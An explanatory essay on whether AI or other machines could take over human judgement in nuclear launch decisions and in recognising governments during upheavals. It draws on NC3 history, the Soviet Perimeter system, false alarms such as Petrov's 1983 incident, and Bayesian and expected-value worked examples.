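# Could machines replace human judgement in nuclear crises and political upheavals?

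## What would it mean to let a machine decide in a crisis?

Nuclear-armed states watch for attack with satellites, radars and computers, and they have procedures for ordering or withholding nuclear use. Together, the sensors, communications, people and procedures are called nuclear command and control, or nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Governments are now bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into the parts that warn of an attack and advise leaders, which has revived an old question about whether a machine could make the decision itself. The question also arises in crises with no nuclear threat. In a political upheaval, meaning a revolution, coup or mass uprising in which rival groups dispute who governs, leaders abroad have to act before anyone knows who has won.

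In a nuclear crisis, an aide might tell a president that satellites have picked up missiles rising from Russia and that the first warheads may land within half an hour. The president would have to decide whether to fire back before they do. In a political upheaval abroad, soldiers might hold the television station and the head of state might be missing, while a council of officers and an opposition coalition both claim to be in charge. A foreign ministry would have to decide which of the two to recognise as the government, or whether to recognise neither yet.

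Both decisions involve the same five tasks: detecting that something has happened, assessing what it means, drawing up options, choosing one, and carrying it out. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) sets out the Pentagon's list of NC3 functions, which is similar and ranges from monitoring and planning to directing forces. In that list, "decision-making" covers the assessment and consultation around a possible use of nuclear weapons, but not the choice to use them. Only the president can order their use, as the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* explains.

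Replacing a person with a machine means something different for each task in a crisis. Hardly anyone objects to a machine that detects launches. Assessment is harder because, as Agahi (2026) points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, judging whether a launch is a genuine threat takes political and military context that an AI system may lack. Leaders who hand over assessment accept a machine's judgement of what another government intends. A machine that draws up the options leaves the choice with a person but controls what that person sees, and a president with minutes to decide is unlikely to think of an option it left out. If the machine makes the choice, its goals determine the decision. A machine that carries out the order removes the crews who might have questioned it, as the Soviet Union partly did with Perimeter, a system for passing on launch orders if an attack had killed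 the leadership.

For the foreign ministry, by contrast, nearly all the difficulty lies in assessment, because no sensor can detect who the government is the way a satellite detects a rocket's heat. Execution only requires a spokesperson to read out a statement, so automating it would gain nothing.

### From a heat plume to a launch order

Bruce Blair, a former US Minuteman missile launch officer who became a critic of rapid launch, worked out how the American launch decision process would run after a Russian missile launch. The approximate times below come from his *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). The right-hand column matches his steps to the five tasks.

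| Minutes after launch | What happens | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite picks up the missile's hot exhaust | Detect |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America | Assess |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and dial in advisers | Assess |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president on responses and recommends one | Draw up options |
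| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight and warning teams confirm the attack | Detect, assess |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates | Choose |
| 17–20 | The president names an option and proves their identity with a code; the Pentagon sends the order | Execute |
| 20–27 | Crews authenticate the order, unlock the land-based missiles and fire them | Execute |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode on US territory | |

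The president starts deliberating before the radar data arrive. But the American system looks for what the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on NC3 calls "dual phenomenology", agreement between two independent sources that work by different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. If radar confirmation comes at minute 15, Blair's timeline leaves the president two minutes to deliberate with data from both sources.

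Estimates of how long the president would have vary, partly because they count different things. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the command of nuclear forces reports less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, counts only the time for weighing options and estimates two or three minutes at best. Missiles from submarines near the American coast might arrive in half the time of those from Russia. At Blair's pace, the Pentagon would then send the order to retaliate after the first explosions.

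This hurry comes from deterrence, which means preventing an act by threatening harm that outweighs its benefit. Deterrence depends on credibility, the degree to which the other side believes the threat. A state that could lose all its weapons in one surprise attack has little left to threaten with, so nuclear powers want to be capable of a second strike, which is retaliation by forces that have survived the enemy's first attack. Submarines at sea are good for this because they are hard to find, but missiles in silos are vulnerable because the enemy knows where the silos are. Launch on warning means firing those missiles after a warning of attack but before any enemy warhead has landed. Since missiles can't be recalled, a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

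Declassified records collected by the National Security Archive (2019) show that officials argued about this bargain from the start. Harold Brown, later defence secretary, thought in 1970 that the prospect of a launch on warning would discourage Moscow from attacking the American silos. William Odom, on the White House staff in 1979, objected that the warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos anyway. Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy, reportedly swore that the United States would never launch on warning, even if it had to build 10,000 missiles to make sure enough survived.

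McNamara's position matters to the case for machines because speed is one of their chief attractions in a nuclear crisis, and part of the need for speed comes from a posture that governments have chosen. Submarines that can survive an attack give leaders more time to decide, which reduces the need for a fast computer. Erin Dumbacher, of the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a proposal that would also give them more time. The president would "decide under attack" by choosing to retaliate but ordering the military to wait until a set later hour. If the warning turned out to be false in the meantime, the missiles would not yet have been launched.

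### Support and delegation

Military writers describe the human role by its place in a "loop". A person in the loop must approve the action, a person on the loop can only stop a system that acts by itself, and a person out of the loop has no part in it. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* traces the first of these definitions to a 2012 US Defense Department policy on weapons that select and engage targets. These terms are harder to apply to a chain of five tasks, because a person may be in the loop for the choice but out of it for detection.

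Erskine and Miller (2026) draw a more useful line for decisions about whether to go to war at all. In *Computer says, "war"?*, they separate automated resort to force from decision support. In automated resort to force, a system determines and carries out actions that amount to starting a war. Examples include autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles that react to one another until a clash escalates in intensity or scope, or an automatic response to a cyberattack. This is delegation, meaning that the system has the authority to decide and act without further human approval. In decision support, a system supplies assessments, forecasts or options to a person, who remains the final judge even if the system has displaced some of the staff who used to advise.

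Erskine and Miller find very little support anywhere for delegating the nuclear decision to a machine, and they expect AI to inform that decision instead. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, use official documents to reach a similar forecast for the United States, where they expect AI to be used mainly for warning and decision support and less for targeting. Even these uses may come slowly, since Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than ordinary planning and intelligence work.

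The distinction is clear in principle but can blur in practice. A president might have three minutes to decide and only one assessment to go on, produced by a machine and marked "high confidence". The president still chooses, but if the machine was given all the evidence that could count against the assessment and its output includes none of it, the choice has mostly been made already. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* makes this point about leaders who depend on AI-generated assessments, and Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue that time pressure and opaque systems can leave people with little influence over a decision that is formally theirs. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, has a similar effect.

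### Rules, learned patterns and language models

"Machine" can mean several different things. The oldest is fixed-rule automation, in which programmers write the conditions in advance and the same input always gives the same output. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes missile-warning systems of this type, which identify a launch and its trajectory by rule and pass the result to human operators for validation. Nuclear planners have liked such systems because they can inspect the reasoning. But the systems can fail in situations the programmers did not foresee. In October 1960, a new radar in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty after its signals bounced off the rising moon. The political scientist Nathan Orlando recounts this episode in an article that RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*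 summarised in Russian.

Machine learning finds its own patterns in data. Agahi mentions software that the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks by an object's speed, shape and altitude. A program like this may well catch things no one wrote a rule for. But it has to learn from examples, and because there has never been a nuclear missile attack, the only examples are tests, space launches and simulations.

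A large language model (LLM) is a machine-learning system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including advice and reasoning. It could turn a night's intelligence reports into a page for the president on Moscow's intentions, or assess for the foreign ministry which faction looks stronger. Erskine and Miller warn that LLMs predict the next likely symbol and were not designed to seek the truth. This describes the core of the training better than the finished product, because developers then reward answers that people prefer or that prove correct. Still, none of that training guarantees that a fluent paragraph about an adversary's intentions is true.

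### The fully rational machine

Arguments about today's systems go out of date quickly, so it helps to have an ideal case as well. A fully rational machine updates its beliefs correctly on the evidence and chooses the act with the highest expected value for the goals it was given. No one has built one. The quantity it maximises is

EV(a) = Σ P(s | e) × U(a, s)

where *a* is an act, *s* is a possible state of the world and *e* is the evidence so far. P(s | e) is the probability of that state given the evidence, U(a, s) is the value of the act if that state is the real one, and Σ means adding up over all the states.

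Suppose the foreign ministry uses such a machine, and the officers' council will either last or collapse. Recognising the council now is worth 10 if it lasts and −20 if it collapses, because its successors will remember. Waiting is worth 4 if the council lasts and 0 if it collapses. The machine estimates that the council has a 60 per cent chance of lasting.

- Recognise now: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
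- Wait: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4

So the machine waits. It would switch to recognising the council at about 77 per cent. At 80 per cent, for example, recognition would have a value of 4 and waiting a value of 3.2.

The 60 per cent depends partly on the odds the machine started with. Suppose the head of the army has just appeared on television beside the council, and that such an appearance is twice as likely if the council is going to last as if it is not. Correct updating then doubles the odds that the council will last. A machine that began the day at odds of 3 to 4 (about 43 per cent) ends at 3 to 2 (60 per cent), while one that began at 2 to 1 (about 67 per cent) ends at 4 to 1 (80 per cent). The first machine waits and the second recognises the council, although both updated correctly on the same broadcast. Further evidence would probably bring their estimates together, but the crisis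 may be over first.

The goals also come from outside the formula. If the probability is again 60 per cent but the ministry serves a government that cares less about offending the council's successors, the −20 might become −5. Recognition is then worth 4, which is better than waiting. The formula cannot determine whether −20 or −5 is right. That number has to come from a minister, a programmer or a training process whose results nobody has fully checked. In the missile case, the numbers would have to include a value for the lives of millions of people in the other country. A machine that set this value at zero would be just as rational, in this sense, as one that did not.

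### Two simple answers

Could even a fully rational machine take over the decision in a missile confrontation, or in a revolution where it is unclear who is who? The simplest argument that it could is that machines lack human panic and bias. A president woken at night with minutes to decide is in a very poor condition to judge well. Erskine and Miller quote the writer Tom Nichols on defence analysts who wonder whether AI, being faster and more dispassionate, could take on some of the decision-making. Nichols himself thinks the idea "spectacularly dangerous". Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, grants that some traditional tests for a just war, such as a reasonable prospect of success, look well suited to a machine that calculates probabilities, but he later disputes this optimism.

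I think this answer is right about people but proves less about machines than it seems to. Even if nobody in the foreign ministry panicked, the −20 would still be somebody's judgement. Calm also doesn't make existing systems unbiased, since LLMs learned from what people wrote.

The simplest argument that machines could not replace human judgement is that humans supply something calculation leaves out. *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023) identifies this as abduction, reasoning from scattered clues to the explanation that best fits them, whereas machine learning generalises from past cases. This objection has some force even against the ideal machine, because its formula sums only over the states on its list. A table with two outcomes gives no weight to the possibility that the army splits and a third group takes the capital. It is much less clear that the objection still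 holds against LLMs, which do propose explanations for unfamiliar cases. Orlando goes further, arguing that a purely rational approach to nuclear deterrence leads to catastrophe. One of his cases is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of five American missiles to be false because a real first strike would have involved far more.

If the machine lacks knowledge, which seems to have been the basis of Petrov's reason, designers could in principle build it into the machine's starting beliefs. If it lacks a reluctance to kill that holds even when killing has the better expected outcome, better evidence will not produce that reluctance, and someone would first have to decide whether a leader ought to have it.

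## How much of nuclear command has been automated so far?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union automated most of the work of detecting an attack, and the Soviet Union also automated much of the work of carrying out a launch order. As far as the public evidence shows, neither country ever let a machine decide to launch. The Soviet Union came closest with Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, but the officers and engineers who worked on it disagree about how close it came. American plans for AI mostly concern the work before and after the decision whether to launch.

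### Warning computers and ready-made plans

In the early 1950s the United States began building the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a network of radars and computers for tracking Soviet bombers. According to *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), Soviet long-range missiles and the Sputnik satellite forced rapid upgrades from 1957. New radars in the far north formed the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, whose Greenland station produced the 1960 false alarm set off by the rising moon. From 1970, satellites with infrared sensors also gave warning of missile launches around the world.

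None of these computers could launch anything. The North American Aerospace Defense Command ran the sensors and judged whether an attack was under way, while a separate organisation, Strategic Air Command, controlled the bombers and missiles. Hays says this separation was meant to reduce the risk of an automatic or accidental launch. A training tape in 1979 and a faulty computer chip in 1980 tested it by generating false warnings of a Soviet attack. Nuclear forces went to a higher state of alert, but people had to judge the warnings before anyone could launch a weapon, and nobody did.

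Planners also did much of the work on options long before any crisis. In 1960 the defence secretary decided that the number and speed of Soviet weapons called for a joint Air Force and Navy planning staff. Later that year the staff produced the first Single Integrated Operational Plan, which matched weapons to targets in advance. No computer made the choice here either, but the effect on a president was a little like automation, because other people had already done the thinking, based on their own assumptions about what the war would look like. By 1980 this was worrying enough that the president issued a directive requiring more flexible targeting.

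American planners also had to prepare for the death of the president and the destruction of the main headquarters. A "fail-deadly" system retaliates when its controllers go silent, whereas a "fail-safe" system does nothing. The United States mostly relied on people to ensure retaliation. From 1961 to 1990 it always kept an aircraft, codenamed Looking Glass, in the air, whose crew could order a launch if the command centres on the ground were destroyed. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, adds that American commanders had advance authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He traced such arrangements from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s but could only presume that they still applied when he wrote.

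The United States also had most of the parts for a more automatic system. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, lists rockets that could broadcast launch orders and sensors that could detect the shock and radiation of a nuclear explosion. He writes that the United States never combined them because it feared an accident. Some American analysts have since proposed an American dead hand.

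### Why the Soviet Union built Perimeter

The ordinary Soviet launch system was fast. Varfolomei Korobushin, a general who had been responsible for control systems in the Soviet missile forces, gave the timings in a 1992 interview collected for the Pentagon in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). Radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed. The leaders might need 10 minutes to decide. Their order would then reach every launch site in 13 seconds, and the missiles would need 60 seconds to get ready. The total of 11 minutes and 13 seconds would leave less than three minutes to spare.

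People took ten of those minutes and machines little more than one, so faster machines would have saved almost no time. The only way left to save much time was to shorten the leaders' own deliberation.

Soviet planners mostly looked for a way to avoid the race. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a high-level commission that recommended relying on a second strike. (Korobushin remembered the plan as launch on warning instead.) A second strike did not require many launchers to survive. Under the assumptions in one document that Podvig cites, about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, and these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. But the surviving launchers would be useless if the attack had killed everyone who could order them to fire, or had cut the communication lines that carried the order.

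### Perimeter, step by step

Blair, Podvig and Thompson each describe how Perimeter would have worked. Thompson's main source was Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped build it. Together, their accounts give five steps.

1. The leadership switches the system on. In peacetime, Podvig explains, the equipment is physically unable to carry out a launch order. The general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff would probably confer by telephone and then send a "preliminary command" to make it work. Since this was not yet an order to launch, they could send it on fairly weak evidence.
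2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Thompson lists seismic shock, radiation and air pressure, and some of the Soviet witnesses add a flash of light.
3. The system checks whether it still has a line to the General Staff's war room. If the line is open and no further signs of attack arrive for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system treats the leaders as alive and shuts down.
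4. If the line is dead, the authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker. That could be a minister whom the leaders had sent there during the crisis, or a junior officer of 25.
5. If that person gives the order, command rockets take off from hardened silos and broadcast launch codes to the surviving missiles. Blair says that their flight would last about 30 minutes and cross all the missile fields, and that the missiles below would fire without any help from their local crews.

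Part of this sequence worked in a test on 13 November 1984. American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart and saw nothing unusual in them. Blair later learned from Russians who had designed and operated the system that the first was a command rocket. It flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed an order to the second, a long-range missile, which left its silo and headed for a test area in Kamchatka. The test is good evidence that the fifth step works, but much weaker evidence that the sensors do, because the General Staff, not a nuclear explosion, set it off.

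Of the five tasks in a crisis decision, machines did the detecting and most of the executing, and there was only one option. Assessment had shrunk to two questions, whether nuclear weapons had exploded and whether the General Staff still answered. Suppose the leaders had switched Perimeter on during a crisis, and one of their own warheads then exploded by accident near Moscow and cut the lines to the war room. The sensors would register a real nuclear explosion, the check for a working line would fail, and authority would pass to the bunker, although no one had attacked. A fixed rule could not tell this accident from an American strike on the leadership. The officer might consider the possibility of an accident, but would have hardly any more information than the sensors provided.

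When Hines asked whether an earthquake could trigger the system accidentally, Korobushin replied that it was off and would come on only in a crisis. That is reassuring about peacetime but less so about a crisis, when Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch would rise. RAND, the American research institute, treats the Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack as one of three main routes to an accidental nuclear war with Russia.

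Perimeter's builders saw it as a safety device that would restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. After the United States put Pershing II missiles in West Germany in 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and the first explosion. A leader who saw an ambiguous signal had a reason to launch at once if he feared dying before he could retaliate. With Perimeter he could switch the system on and wait, and if the signal turned out to be a flock of geese, nothing would happen. Yarynich was proud of the system and is not a neutral witness, but his explanation fits the procedure that Podvig describes, in which leaders could send the preliminary command early and put off the launch decision until bombs had gone off. If this is right, automating the last steps gave people more time to decide, whereas critics of automation usually fear that it will give them less.

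### How automatic was it?

The hardest question about Perimeter is whether the fourth step existed, or whether the sensors could fire the command rockets without anyone in the bunker deciding to. Four insiders have given accounts. Hines and colleagues report those of Korobushin and the engineer Viktor Surikov, Thompson reports Yarynich's, and the blog post *Dead Hand Revealed* (2010) summarises an interview with the Communist Party adviser Vitalii Kataev.

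| Witness | Former position | Account of the automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin | Deputy chief of staff of the missile forces | It existed. Once the system was on, light, radioactivity and pressure would set off the rockets, with "no need for anyone to push a button" |
| Surikov | Deputy director of a missile research institute | He and his staff designed it, but the military leadership rejected it and it "was never realized" |
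| Kataev | Senior adviser on the defence industry | It existed. Leaders had to release a block first, and the sensors then controlled the launch |
| Yarynich | Colonel in the missile forces and General Staff | The high command turned down every fully automatic design. People in the bunker could launch, but did not have to |

Korobushin and Surikov were both well placed to know. Surikov also said that Korobushin's advice had persuaded Marshal Akhromeev, then probably chief of the General Staff, to reject the design. The written records of their interviews cannot settle the matter, because the interviewers worked from notes, not recordings. Kataev's support for Korobushin carries less weight because he took part in Korobushin's interview, and the two may have influenced each other.

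Soviet documents cited by Podvig, which deserve more weight than memories, show that officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode that they would have activated in a period of threat after warning the adversary. Leaders did not support the idea, and the system never operated in that mode. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation, although Podvig adds that outsiders do not know how much freedom the officers at the reserve command post would have had.

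Part of the quarrel may be about names, because people use "Dead Hand" both for the command rockets, which certainly existed, and for the automatic trigger, which probably never went into service. Korobushin may have described the whole design as if the Soviet Union had finished it. This is an inference, but it would explain how he and Surikov could both be talking about a real project.

### Does Perimeter still run?

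Perimeter's present condition is secret, and the public statements about it conflict. *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, a blog post on Russian defence news, translates a November 2018 report in which Viktor Yesin, a retired general, says that the system "is functioning, and it is even improved". The same blog summarises an article by Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired colonel, who claims that Russia took the system off duty in June 1995 under an arms control treaty. Yesin is the better witness because he headed the main staff of the missile forces from 1994 to 1996 and should have known about any such removal. But he spoke of the system in general and did not mention sensors, so his statement could be true of the command rockets alone.

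More recent evidence is indirect. According to The Moscow Times (2020), President Putin told officials to keep upgrading Russia's nuclear command systems "no matter how modern and advanced they may be today". Russia has probably kept some means of sending launch orders by rocket. Outsiders do not know whether a sensor can set it off or whether any part of it uses machine learning.

### What American officials want from AI

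The United States is replacing much of its Cold War nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system. Hays notes that many components began as analogue equipment and are only now becoming digital, which makes them easier to connect to AI but also easier to attack through computer networks. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports what a panel of officers at a 2025 Air Force conference said they hoped AI would do.

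Major General Ty Neuman, who led planning at the command that runs the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, wanted AI mainly for speed, because new sensors and networks will produce more data than people can process. He also wanted it to find the fastest and safest path for an order from the president to the forces. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using it to predict when equipment will need maintenance and to spot trends in cybersecurity. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, had gone further in 2024, saying that if a president asked how to carry out an idea, he would like to come back with options in a couple of minutes, not a couple of hours.

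All of them excluded the launch decision. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara told the conference that this decision would always belong to the president. In his written statement to the Senate in March 2025, which Hays quotes, Cotton promised a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" that decision. Taken literally, this promise would also cover the warning assessment a president hears and the route an order takes.

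The message-routing proposal shows how hard that promise may be to keep. Neuman argued that AI must choose the path because no operator could work out which of a hundred signals an enemy had compromised. He also argued that a human must stay in the loop because corrupt data could make the AI's output wrong. But an operator who cannot tell which paths are safe cannot check the AI's choice. In Blair's timeline of an American launch, the president's order has about three minutes to go out. A person could approve the AI's route in that time, but the approval would add almost nothing to the safety of the message.

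Cotton's faster options would save time, and the president might get one that fits the crisis better than anything planners wrote years earlier. But they raise a different problem, one that also came up with the war plans of 1960. Officers would have only minutes to examine a plan that software had just assembled, whereas they had time to argue over the old plans before a crisis.

All this public information consists of hopes and promises, and it does not show which AI tools already run inside American NC3 or how well they work. Work on AI for the cybersecurity of NC3 continues, but nuclear uses remain a low priority, as Scharre and Depp describe. Outside the nuclear field, the Pentagon has already used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in recent operations in Iran.

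AI can influence a nuclear decision even if NC3 itself contains none, so the low priority given to nuclear AI is only limited reassurance. In a war with a nuclear-armed state, the president would judge the enemy's intentions largely from ordinary intelligence reports. If AI has sorted and summarised those reports, it has influenced the decision.

### Russia and China

Russia has published more about its command posts and doctrine than about the software behind them. Ryabikhin describes a national defence centre, open since December 2014, with a separate control centre for the nuclear forces. Russia's 2020 doctrine allows nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks Russia may have added such wording to keep an attacker guessing and that the basic procedure has probably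 not changed. If he is wrong, Russian leaders might act on the warning system alone, without waiting for an explosion to confirm the attack. An error in the system's software would then be far more dangerous than it was under the Soviet procedure.

In November 2024, China and the United States publicly agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. China keeps the software used by its warning centres and planning staffs secret, and the agreement does not require disclosure. China could have a machine write every assessment that its leaders read in a crisis without breaking the agreement.

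## What would a perfectly rational machine do with a missile warning?

In peacetime, a fully rational machine would almost certainly treat a missile warning as false, because there have been many false alarms and no nuclear missile attacks. In a severe crisis, its response is much harder to predict because it depends on probabilities that nobody can measure and on how the machine's makers weigh one catastrophe against another. The alarm that Stanislav Petrov rejected in 1983 is a good test case, although the popular account of it is partly wrong.

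### The night of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight, Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Oko, a new set of satellites monitoring the American missile fields. Soviet radars could give about 15 minutes' warning, because they could detect a warhead only once it had risen above the horizon. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that the Soviet Union hoped satellites would extend this to perhaps 30 minutes. Petrov's centre had to validate any satellite warning for the main early-warning command centre.

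A siren went off and a panel on the wall lit up with the word "LAUNCH". *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), which draws on a book by the journalist David Hoffman, says the system gave the report "high reliability". The computer then reported more launches, five in all, and the message changed to "MISSILE ATTACK". Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* quotes Petrov as recalling that he and his crew spent the first 15 seconds in shock. Less than five minutes after the alert began, he had decided it was false, and he telephoned his commanders to tell them.

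His main reason was the number of missiles. His training had taught him to expect hundreds in an American attack, and he thought nobody would start a war with five. He also knew the system's weaknesses better than most duty officers. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning Oko's programs, and says the system went into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready. Korducki adds that the lack of radar confirmation made Petrov more suspicious. It probably should not have, because by Forden and colleagues' timings, the radars could not have detected real missiles so early. Petrov never claimed to have been certain, and spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut".

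The likely cause was sunlight. The satellite on watch, the sun and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, had come almost exactly into line. Forden and colleagues think that high clouds over the base reflected sunlight towards the satellite, and that the computer reported a new launch each time another cloud did so. The designers had chosen a low viewing angle to keep natural light out of the sensors, but around the autumn equinox that angle let sunlight in. A program that should have filtered out such reflections failed, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL.

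Accounts differ on what Petrov's orders required. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) gives the common version, in which he chose not to pass the warning on and a report from him could have led to immediate retaliation. RTVI's summary of Orlando's article goes further and says his superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch. But Podvig told Korducki that the alert went automatically to several higher command centres and that Petrov could neither order nor prevent a launch. At most, the leadership would have sent the preliminary command and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig's version fits the Soviet documents on launch procedure much better. Petrov's task was to judge whether the warning was true, and he judged correctly under great pressure, but he probably did not prevent a nuclear war.

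### Four more false alarms

In October 1960, the Greenland radar mistook the rising moon for an attack. Time magazine, in a review of a television reconstruction, reported that the commander rejected the warning because the computers showed no launch point or impact point for the objects. Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* adds a story in which an officer asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned that he was at the United Nations in New York. Khrushchev was indeed there, but a popular history site is weak evidence that his visit decided the matter.

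On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) and other headquarters showed a mass Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that software simulating an attack was running as a test and somehow got through to the live display, correcting newspaper reports that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force chief of staff that a four-month investigation could not reproduce the exact failure or establish whether a person or a computer had caused it.

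The alarms of June 1980 came from a chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD kept its lines open by constantly sending the other command posts a message with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go, and the chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the next half hour from declassified documents. At one point a display, probably the Pentagon's, showed 220 missiles that had already landed.

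In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights, and Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile. By the usual account, the warning went as far as President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

### What a warning is worth

Bayes' rule is the formula for updating a probability when new evidence comes in. Applied to a missile warning, it compares how often real attacks would trigger warnings with how often other causes do. The inputs below are illustrative because nobody knows the true values.

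- The chance of an attack is 1 per cent a year.
- The system detects 99 per cent of attacks.
- There is one serious false alarm a year.

Over 10,000 such years there would be 100 attacks, which would set off 99 warnings, and 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,099 warnings would be real. In symbols,

P(attack | warning) = (0.01 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.99 + 1) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1 per cent. A system that catches 99 attacks in 100 can therefore be wrong in 99 of every 100 warnings it gives, simply because attacks are so rare. The "high reliability" on Petrov's panel and the 99.9 per cent certainty reported from Greenland may have described how closely the signals resembled missiles. Neither could have been the probability of an attack unless the computer also had some estimate of how likely war was that night.

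Petrov also knew that the warning showed only five missiles. Suppose that half of all false alarms look that small, but only one real attack in 100 does. About five missiles would then appear in 5,000 of the 10,000 false alarms and in about one of the 99 real warnings. The chance that Petrov was looking at an attack falls to roughly 1 in 5,000, or 0.02 per cent. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) gives some support to this step, concluding that the system could detect a massive attack but was less dependable for single missiles. If that was already true in 1983, a real attack by hundreds of missiles would probably not have shown up as five.

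One serious false alarm a year is, if anything, an underestimate. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of a Senate investigation, records that American command posts held 147 conferences from January 1979 to June 1980 about detections that might have threatened North America. Four alarms went on to a higher-level "threat assessment conference". They came from a falling rocket body, the simulated attack, a Soviet training launch and the faulty chip. At that rate of more than two a year, the chance that a warning is real drops from 1 per cent to about 0.4 per cent.

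The 1 per cent chance of attack matters far more. It might be reasonable for an ordinary year, but not for a week in which two nuclear powers are already shooting at each other. The table changes only how likely an attack was before the warning came, and still assumes a single false alarm a year.

| Chance of attack before the warning | After a warning | After learning that there are only five missiles |
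|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 1% | 0.02% |
| 1% a week | 34% | 1% |
| 10% a week | 84% | 9% |

The sensors are equally good in all three rows. A machine that updated its beliefs perfectly would dismiss the warning in the first row but take the same warning very seriously in the last.

It isn't obvious which row applied in September 1983. Earlier that month Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and the United States was about to put new missiles in Europe. A Soviet general who believed Washington was planning a first strike would have chosen a much higher number than a diplomat who thought the Americans were only posturing. By then there had been too few nuclear crises, none of them followed by a nuclear attack, for past frequencies to show who was right. Someone would have had to give the machine one of these numbers, or a rule for working it out from the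 news.

The factor of 50 is no more certain, because it rests on a belief about American plans. If the United States had wanted to kill the Soviet leadership before launching its main attack, it might well have started with a few missiles, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter partly out of fear of such a strike. Cutting the factor from 50 to 5 raises the 9 per cent in the last row to about 51 per cent. The estimates could also be too high, because forces move about and run exercises in a crisis, which could make false alarms more frequent. If false alarms came ten times as often, the 84 per cent would fall to 34 per cent.

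### When to launch

A probability doesn't settle what to do. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *W* the loss from waiting if it is, and *F* the loss from launching on a false alarm. Then the machine should launch only if

p × W > (1 − p) × F

*W* is smaller than it first appears. Firing back doesn't stop the missiles already on their way, so most of the people they would kill die in either case. Waiting adds the loss of missiles in their silos and a weaker retaliation, and a country with submarines at sea loses less of its ability to retaliate. *F* is the harm from starting a nuclear war by mistake, including the deaths in the country that had done nothing and the deaths at home when it retaliates.

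At Petrov's 0.02 per cent, launching would make sense only if *W* were about 5,000 times *F*, and it is hard to imagine a government accepting that ratio. At 9 per cent, *W* would have to be about ten times *F*, and at 84 per cent, only about a fifth of *F*.

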